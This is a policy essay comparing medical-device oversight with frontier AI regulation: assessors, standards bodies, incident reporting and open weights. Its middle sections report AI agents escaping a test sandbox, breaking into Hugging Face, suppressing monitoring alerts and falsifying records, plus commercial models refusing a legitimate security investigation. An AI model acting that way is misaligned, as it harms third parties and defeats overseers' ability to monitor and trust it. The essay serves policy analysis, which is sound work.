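Public databases are the easiest channel for other countries to use. Freshfields notes that the Commission wants EU incident reporting to align with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which runs an AI Incidents Monitor. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, it records dramatic failures better than common, minor ones.

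Lawsuits deal with some of the slower harms. By November 2026, at least eight American states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. A court can force a company to hand over documents, but usually does so long after the harm has occurred.

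### What a joint registry has that AI lacks

A joint replacement registry records how many people received each implant, counts the same outcome for all of them and follows them for years, but no channel for detecting harm from AI does any of these things.

Developers can count accounts, but one business account may serve a million people. If a model's weights are downloadable, developers can count downloads at most. Many of those harmed, such as a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into, are not users and would not be on a customer list.

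Harm from AI is harder to track than revision surgery, which is a clear event that hospitals record in much the same way everywhere. The harm can be a fraud, a wrong diagnosis or a break-in, and police and hospital records rarely show which model, if any, played a part. People also switch between models, and developers replace them within months. Customer data kept for 30 days may be enough to investigate a jailbreak but not a harm that takes a year to develop.

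Suppose that each year 10 in every 100,000 people suffer a particular harm, and that a chatbot raises this to 11 among its users. With 100 million users, that means 11,000 cases instead of 10,000. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 200, so the increase would be easy to detect with a registry. Without one, the extra 1,000 cases would be scattered among thousands of doctors in many countries, and nobody would see a pattern. Even with a registry, investigators would have to rule out other explanations, such as people already at risk using chatbots more.

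Investigators can reconstruct a single incident more easily with an AI model than with a hip implant, because a developer can store every action the model took and much of its written reasoning. An implant leaves no record of how it wore down.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5.21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on national security export controls and covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening, presumably because it could not quickly check who was American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they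 needed controls to check users' nationality.

The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

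This account comes from a company that was losing sales, and officials may have had evidence they did not share with it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

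The withdrawal took hours and applied everywhere, whereas DePuy withdrew the ASR hip country by country. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the withdrawal protected people in every country that same night. Otherwise, foreign users lost a service for more than two weeks because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

The order was not designed as a recall. As written, it would have let an American in Paris keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a French engineer in Ohio. That makes some sense as a defense against foreign spies, but much less as a response to a faulty product, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

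Because access can be restored easily, a government can reasonably suspend an AI model on weaker evidence than it would need to recommend removing an implant. A woman who had an intact PIP implant removed unnecessarily could not undo the operation. Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so the same standard applied consistently would stop nearly all new releases. The loss would then be much greater than 18 days without two models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

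### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in-house, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped an environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the following dates.

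| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff investigate an outage the agents had caused; tests later resume |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own tests to the intrusion |
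| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The harm came mainly from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was also involved, but in an internal version with fewer safeguards. Because the harm did not come from a public release, a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

The victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion first, through automated monitoring that uses AI to sort through security alerts. The company stopped the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

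OpenAI had the earliest warning but missed its importance, and the people who handled the outage in July did not realise what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That result may overstate how well the system would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

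The company now requires such monitoring whenever it tests its most capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. But OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Newsday.

### Did anyone have to report it?

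The incident apparently did not have to be reported in California. Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been hurt, which ruled out most of the categories of reportable incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the remaining category, deception, which must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. They think the break-in arguably met the first condition but probably not the second. They also point out that nobody can judge such conditions without the details a report is supposed to provide. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

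OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, much sooner than the 15 days California allows. But such early disclosure is up to the company, and a developer whose victim had not already announced a break-in would have less reason to come forward. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked California for a stronger law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

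### How METR investigated

OpenAI invited METR, working with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They published their findings on 26 August, about six and a half weeks after the break-in, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

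OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions agreed with the investigators. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

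METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. METR found several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records, in tests that the investigators found easy to spot.

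METR also acknowledged that it wanted other developers to invite outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. Investigators who need a company's permission to enter will always face this kind of pressure, as notified bodies did when manufacturers could take their business elsewhere. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

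### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that the models had escaped and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents.

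The claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which predate frontier AI. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up the profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $200,000, so the orders could matter much more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

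A lawsuit can reveal information that other oversight does not, as the figure of 80 incidents shows. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether there was a wider pattern, and California's reporting law had not required OpenAI to disclose the most serious known case. But the public learned the figure four months after the break-in, and only because a state had the power and money to pursue the company.

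### What can be undone

A developer can switch off a model it serves faster than any manufacturer can recall an implant, and without anyone needing surgery. OpenAI was also able to withdraw its internal prototype, which it deactivated and encrypted while restricting researchers' access. This speed is valuable partly because a popular model reaches people so quickly. The ASR implant reached about 93,000 people in seven years, while Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions".

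Downloaded weights are harder to withdraw than an implant because the developer cannot recall the copies. If the June order had applied to an open-weight model, it could have stopped little more than new downloads from the developer. This permanence can also help defenders. Once Hugging Face had GLM-5.2 on its own computers, no company or government could cut off its investigation by withdrawing the model.

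Some harms outlast a complete withdrawal. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords and other credentials after the agents had gone. Agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset, and shutting down OpenAI's model could not retrieve any copies that other people had made. If the states' claims about ChatGPT and suicide are true, withdrawing the product cannot reverse those deaths either.

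The value of early detection therefore depends on the form of release. Suppose a model causes ten harmful incidents a day and people would use it for two years if nobody stopped them. If the developer serves the model and switches it off on noticing the problem, noticing on day 10 instead of day 30 reduces the total from 300 incidents to 100. If people have downloaded the weights and keep using them, the total is about 7,300 in both cases. An early warning would then help only if potential victims could use it to protect themselves.

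## Which medical remedies could work for frontier AI

In December 2026, governments and companies were still planning audits, certificates and licences for frontier models, so they could build in the safeguards that Europe added to its device rules only after patients were hurt.

### Who pays, chooses and inspects the assessor

Any plan for certifying AI has to settle who pays the assessor, who chooses it and who inspects it, three questions that Europe's medical device rules handled badly.

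The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies, but not for frontier models. They will assess some high-risk systems, mainly ones that identify people from their faces or other physical features, while most providers of other stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. A national authority designates and monitors the body, and the Commission and other member states can object before it starts work. The Act does not require joint assessments, but each body must tell the others which certificates it has refused. A provider could still learn which bodies are lenient by asking for quotations.

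The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of frontier models itself and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers cannot switch to another supervisor. But the Office does not approve models before release, and approval would require far more testing staff and early access to every model.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a system closer to device certification. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Every developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of them but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. The government would audit the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target. Because the regulators would compete for clients, they would have an incentive to invent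 better methods, including AI that monitors other AI.

Europe's device system had most of these features but did not measure outcomes. National authorities could not compare certifiers by how patients fared, because nobody collected the figures. Governments would also struggle to compare private AI regulators by how many catastrophes their clients caused, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careful regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients a 5% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 77% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. It would take almost 60 years for the chance of at least one catastrophe among the lax regulator's clients to reach 95%. The government would have to judge by test scores and near misses instead, and private regulators could learn to produce good scores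 without making models safer.

Clark and Hadfield accept that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. A small market also gives each client more power over its regulator. If six frontier developers divided their business equally among three regulators, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its income, while a device certifier with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2% if one left.

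Credit rating agencies show the danger of giving clients power over the organisations that assess them. In the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who relied on the ratings. American financial rules required the ratings, but the government did not supervise how they were produced. Clark and Hadfield cite research by Baghai and Becker, who found that Standard & Poor's recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

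Regulators can end up inspecting very few of the assessors they rely on, as happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft makers' own staff do much of its certification work. In the 2014 fiscal year, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these staff and reviewed the work of nine.

Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about MDSAP, the shared audit program for device factories, because an auditor that won over one government would still face several others. They thought it was too early to judge the program's results. Its audits may also miss fraud because they examine quality systems, and PIP continued its fraud while its quality system was approved.

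California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a version of this market. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. But victims would have needed those lawsuits most when a certifier had mistakenly approved a dangerous model. French courts kept TÜV accountable by allowing injured people to sue it as the certifier, and a similar bill could allow such claims against AI certifiers.

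Changing who hires the assessor would address the fee problem more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the assessor, an assessor could reject a model without losing a client.

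### A single American standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single standards body for the United States. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision.

The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule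 could cover foreign and open-weight models too.

With only one body, a developer that was refused could not apply to a competing body. It could still influence which legal category its model fell into. For example, it might tune the model to score just below the frontier threshold, much as device makers used 510(k) clearance to avoid premarket approval. The body would therefore also need to examine models just below the threshold.

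Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, and wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the arrangement that undermined trust in credit ratings. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but critics worry that even the public ones can drift towards the industry's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues would use neutral funding to write the standards, have companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have institutions with a public-interest record run the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

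Access needs that kind of commitment because developers currently grant it one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and discusses how to make the results useful. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why usefulness matters, because it had wide access but covered a narrow list of questions.

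The supervisor could also be a weak point. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But its expertise is in financial markets, so it might depend on the standards body's own assessment of its performance.

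Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raises a different concern, that large developers could write rules smaller ones cannot afford to meet. The large developers already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups but not one that builds a frontier model.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog and hoped to have it working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. In September, OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic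 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposed putting the White House in charge and argued for independent standards and audits of the safety systems that companies already have.

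| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who chooses the assessor | Who inspects the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certifiers under the Directives | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | National authority |
| AI Act notified bodies | Provider | Provider | National authority |
| AI Office, for frontier models | EU budget | No choice | EU courts, on appeal |
| Regulatory markets | Developer | Developer | Licensing government |
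| SB 813, as introduced | Developer | Developer | State attorney general |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly developers | No choice | Federal agency |

### What an assessor can certify

An honest and well-funded assessor would still need a reliable test. Surgeons and regulators could agree on what a failed hip implant looks like, even if they found the failures late. Nguyen and colleagues say frontier AI has no settled science of assessment. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are.

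Even a model that passes every test may fail in use. If testers try 3,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Criminals who made a million attempts might still succeed up to 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the criminals', and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Clark and Hadfield point to cars whose software recognised an emissions test and changed the engine's performance. A frontier model could also behave differently during a test, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

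The number of new models is a smaller problem for reviewers than it first appears. The four American companies in GovAI's study released 375 language models in eight years, about four a month. If each had needed a 30-day review, regulators would have been reviewing about four at a time on average, and fewer if only frontier models needed review.

Changes after approval are harder to handle. A hip implant keeps the same design for years, whereas a developer can change a remotely served model on any day. Requiring another 30-day review for every update would delay security fixes by a month, but if no updates were reviewed, the certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use.

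Nguyen and colleagues therefore want assessors to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version. This suits fast-changing software, but PIP deceived its certifier during the same kind of check because auditors announced their visits. The AI equivalent of a surprise visit would be unannounced access to a developer's internal logs, including logs from unreleased models. With such access, an outsider could have found the agents' unauthorised messages at OpenAI in May 2026, before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

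### Shared tests, with nothing yet to rely on

Reliance between device regulators saved work but could spread one regulator's mistake to many countries. Its nearest AI counterpart is a network of government institutes set up in November 2024. The network does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

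The institutes have run three joint tests, mostly to improve their methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. In the second, led by Singapore, the institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. The third, on AI agents, focused on how to run such tests rather than on which models were safest.

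An institute that tested only in English could miss a weakness that matters in Kenya. If changing the procedure can turn a pass into a fail, institutes in different countries have to agree on the procedure before they can accept each other's results.

The network has moved towards that technical work. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, reports a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated testing and says the institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

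Common methods are only the first step towards reliance. The network does not approve models, so its members have no decisions to share. To work like MDSAP, it would need an agreed test, access to unreleased models and permission to share the results. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and one institute could prevent that institute from passing its results to the others.

National security could also prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. A finding that a model can disable a power station would be one, and a body holding many such findings would be a prime target for spies. They suggest publishing simple ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer and keeping the most dangerous details classified. Allies could then rely on the rating, but they would have to trust evidence they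 could not see. Device regulators rarely faced this problem, because publishing the reasons for rejecting a hip implant does not threaten national security.

### Certifying countries instead of products

A large market can require products to pass a test before they are sold there, which protected Americans from some European devices. This remedy works less well for AI if a model can cause harm in countries where it isn't sold. For example, a criminal abroad could use a model that isn't sold in France to attack a French hospital.

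*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by proposing that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions. Inspectors would check whether a country's laws and regulators met a common standard for overseeing AI. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods were made using AI, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. This would give a country a reason to regulate its developers even if the people they harmed lived elsewhere. The proposal borrows from international bodies that check how governments regulate aviation, shipping and money laundering.

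Preserving a common standard this way is much easier than restoring one, because it takes fewer members. In the two-country model, a government that bore a tenth of the harm gained 2 by dropping its test while its neighbour kept theirs. Suppose that government would lose 15 if all its trade in goods made with AI stopped. Certified countries with slightly more than 13% of that trade could deter it from dropping the test. If its neighbour had already dropped the test, the government would keep its own only if dropping it meant losing more than 12, so the certified countries would need more than 80% of the trade.

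The ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can inspect a shipment of hip implants but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car. A ban on all goods from that country would be simpler to apply but would cost its trading partners much more. The largest markets would also be the hardest to discipline. If the United States deserved to fail the inspection, the organisation might be tempted to pass it anyway, because few countries could afford to refuse American goods. Exporting countries could exert more pressure by withholding advanced chips, since only a few countries make the chips and the equipment needed to produce them.

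OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a related scheme. As Axios describes it, an American-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Withholding models is easier than policing supply chains, but the threat is weaker if a country can download a Chinese open-weight model that is nearly as good. Other governments might also suspect the United States of using safety certificates to help its own companies. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies to hesitate to accept an American industry-funded body as an international arbiter, and would reserve seats on it for them from the start.

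### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

Shared alerts about medical devices could only limit harm that someone had already detected, and they were slow when countries had no agreed procedure. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit in Washington, and created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, although the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

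Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments could settle these details privately, but developers would need to know the thresholds to report incidents in time.

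A channel between governments depends on developers' monitoring and domestic reporting laws, because a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own tests to the Hugging Face break-in, and until then no government could have named the source to another, however good the channel.

Each side also has reason to hide its most serious incidents. If the United States warned that a model had found a new way into banking systems, Beijing would learn what the model could do, and perhaps how. The two governments might still accept a narrower duty to warn each other when a model is acting outside its developer's control and might reach the other's networks, without having to explain how it escaped. Hiding such an incident would also be risky, because the other side could mistake the model's actions for an attack.

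Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Some talks have followed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practice in testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Later that month he said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping that promise.

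### One licence, national or international

Under the EU's central approval of medicines, a refused drug could not be sold anywhere in the EU. Some people have proposed an international body with similar power over AI. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an international authority that could inspect them, require audits and restrict deployment. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear material but lets national governments license reactors, so a body that licensed AI models would need more power than the agency has.

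An international regulator for frontier AI would have to license models before internal deployment, since a dangerous model can cause harm without being sold. Its inspectors would need access to unreleased models in both the United States and China, and each country would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. The European Medicines Agency never had to overcome this distrust, because EU member states share courts and a body of law, and don't expect to use the medicines under review as weapons against each other.

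Governments were not moving towards such a body. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving apart.

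A national licence is a more realistic version of central authorisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block the release of a dangerous model, Axios reports. The MONITOR Act would also require federal approval. Because so many frontier developers are American, such an agency would protect people in many countries without a treaty. But foreigners would have no say in its decisions, and because it would answer to American voters, it might not give full weight to harm abroad. It also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights.

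### When rival regulators are useful

If there is only one regulator, no one can compare its methods with another's. Economists could estimate the value of longer stent trials because Europe and the United States had different rules, and GovAI could link delayed AI releases to privacy enforcement because the EU and the UK enforced similar laws differently. Clark and Hadfield also expect competing regulators to watch each other and expose cheating.

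Such comparisons only work if the different rules affect different people. From 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers, which California does not. But the same companies serve both states, so an audit that makes a model safer in Chicago will usually make it safer in Los Angeles. Comparing harm in the two states would then show no benefit from audits, even if they worked well. Rules on how people use AI are easier to compare, for example if one country lets hospitals rely on a model's diagnoses and its neighbour does not. Comparing jurisdictions is not a good way to find out whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because if one country guessed wrong, others would suffer too.

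Rival assessors could examine the same model instead. If two assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, its developer has a 36% chance of success when it needs only one approval and a 4% chance when it needs both. Disagreements would also show which assessor had missed something, and a government could use that information when renewing licences. The protection would be weaker if both assessors tended to miss the same dangers, and the second test would add expense and could delay a good model. For the few models at the frontier, the expense and delay are small compared with the protection.

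### How many countries have to join

Some of these remedies work as soon as one large market adopts them. Others fail if a single capable country stays out.

| Remedy | Who has to take part | What a country that stays out can do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | One large market | Host launches its own users will see first |
| Shared tests | Countries with strong testing institutes | Use the published methods anyway |
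| Incident channel | The United States and China | Suffer an incident without being warned |
| National licensing | The countries where frontier developers are based | Host a new developer |
| Certifying countries | Most large buyers, and the makers of advanced chips | Trade with other countries that stay out |
| Limits on open-weight release | Every country able to train such a model | Publish weights for the whole world |

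The main AI-developing states could therefore do much without waiting for other states. The United States could create an independent assessor and license its own developers. The United States and China could set thresholds for their incident channel and staff it. None of this requires either country to let the other inspect its models.

Open weights are the hardest case, because a country's own safety test does not protect it from a model someone else has published. In 2026 only a few countries mattered, chiefly the United States and China, though France also had a developer of large open models. The group will grow if training becomes cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2026 would cost about $31 million in 2031 and $1 million in 2036. Two or three governments could enforce a limit at the start of that decade,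 but nearly all governments would have to enforce it by the end. An agreement on open weights could therefore only give more time to prepare defences against what the models can do.
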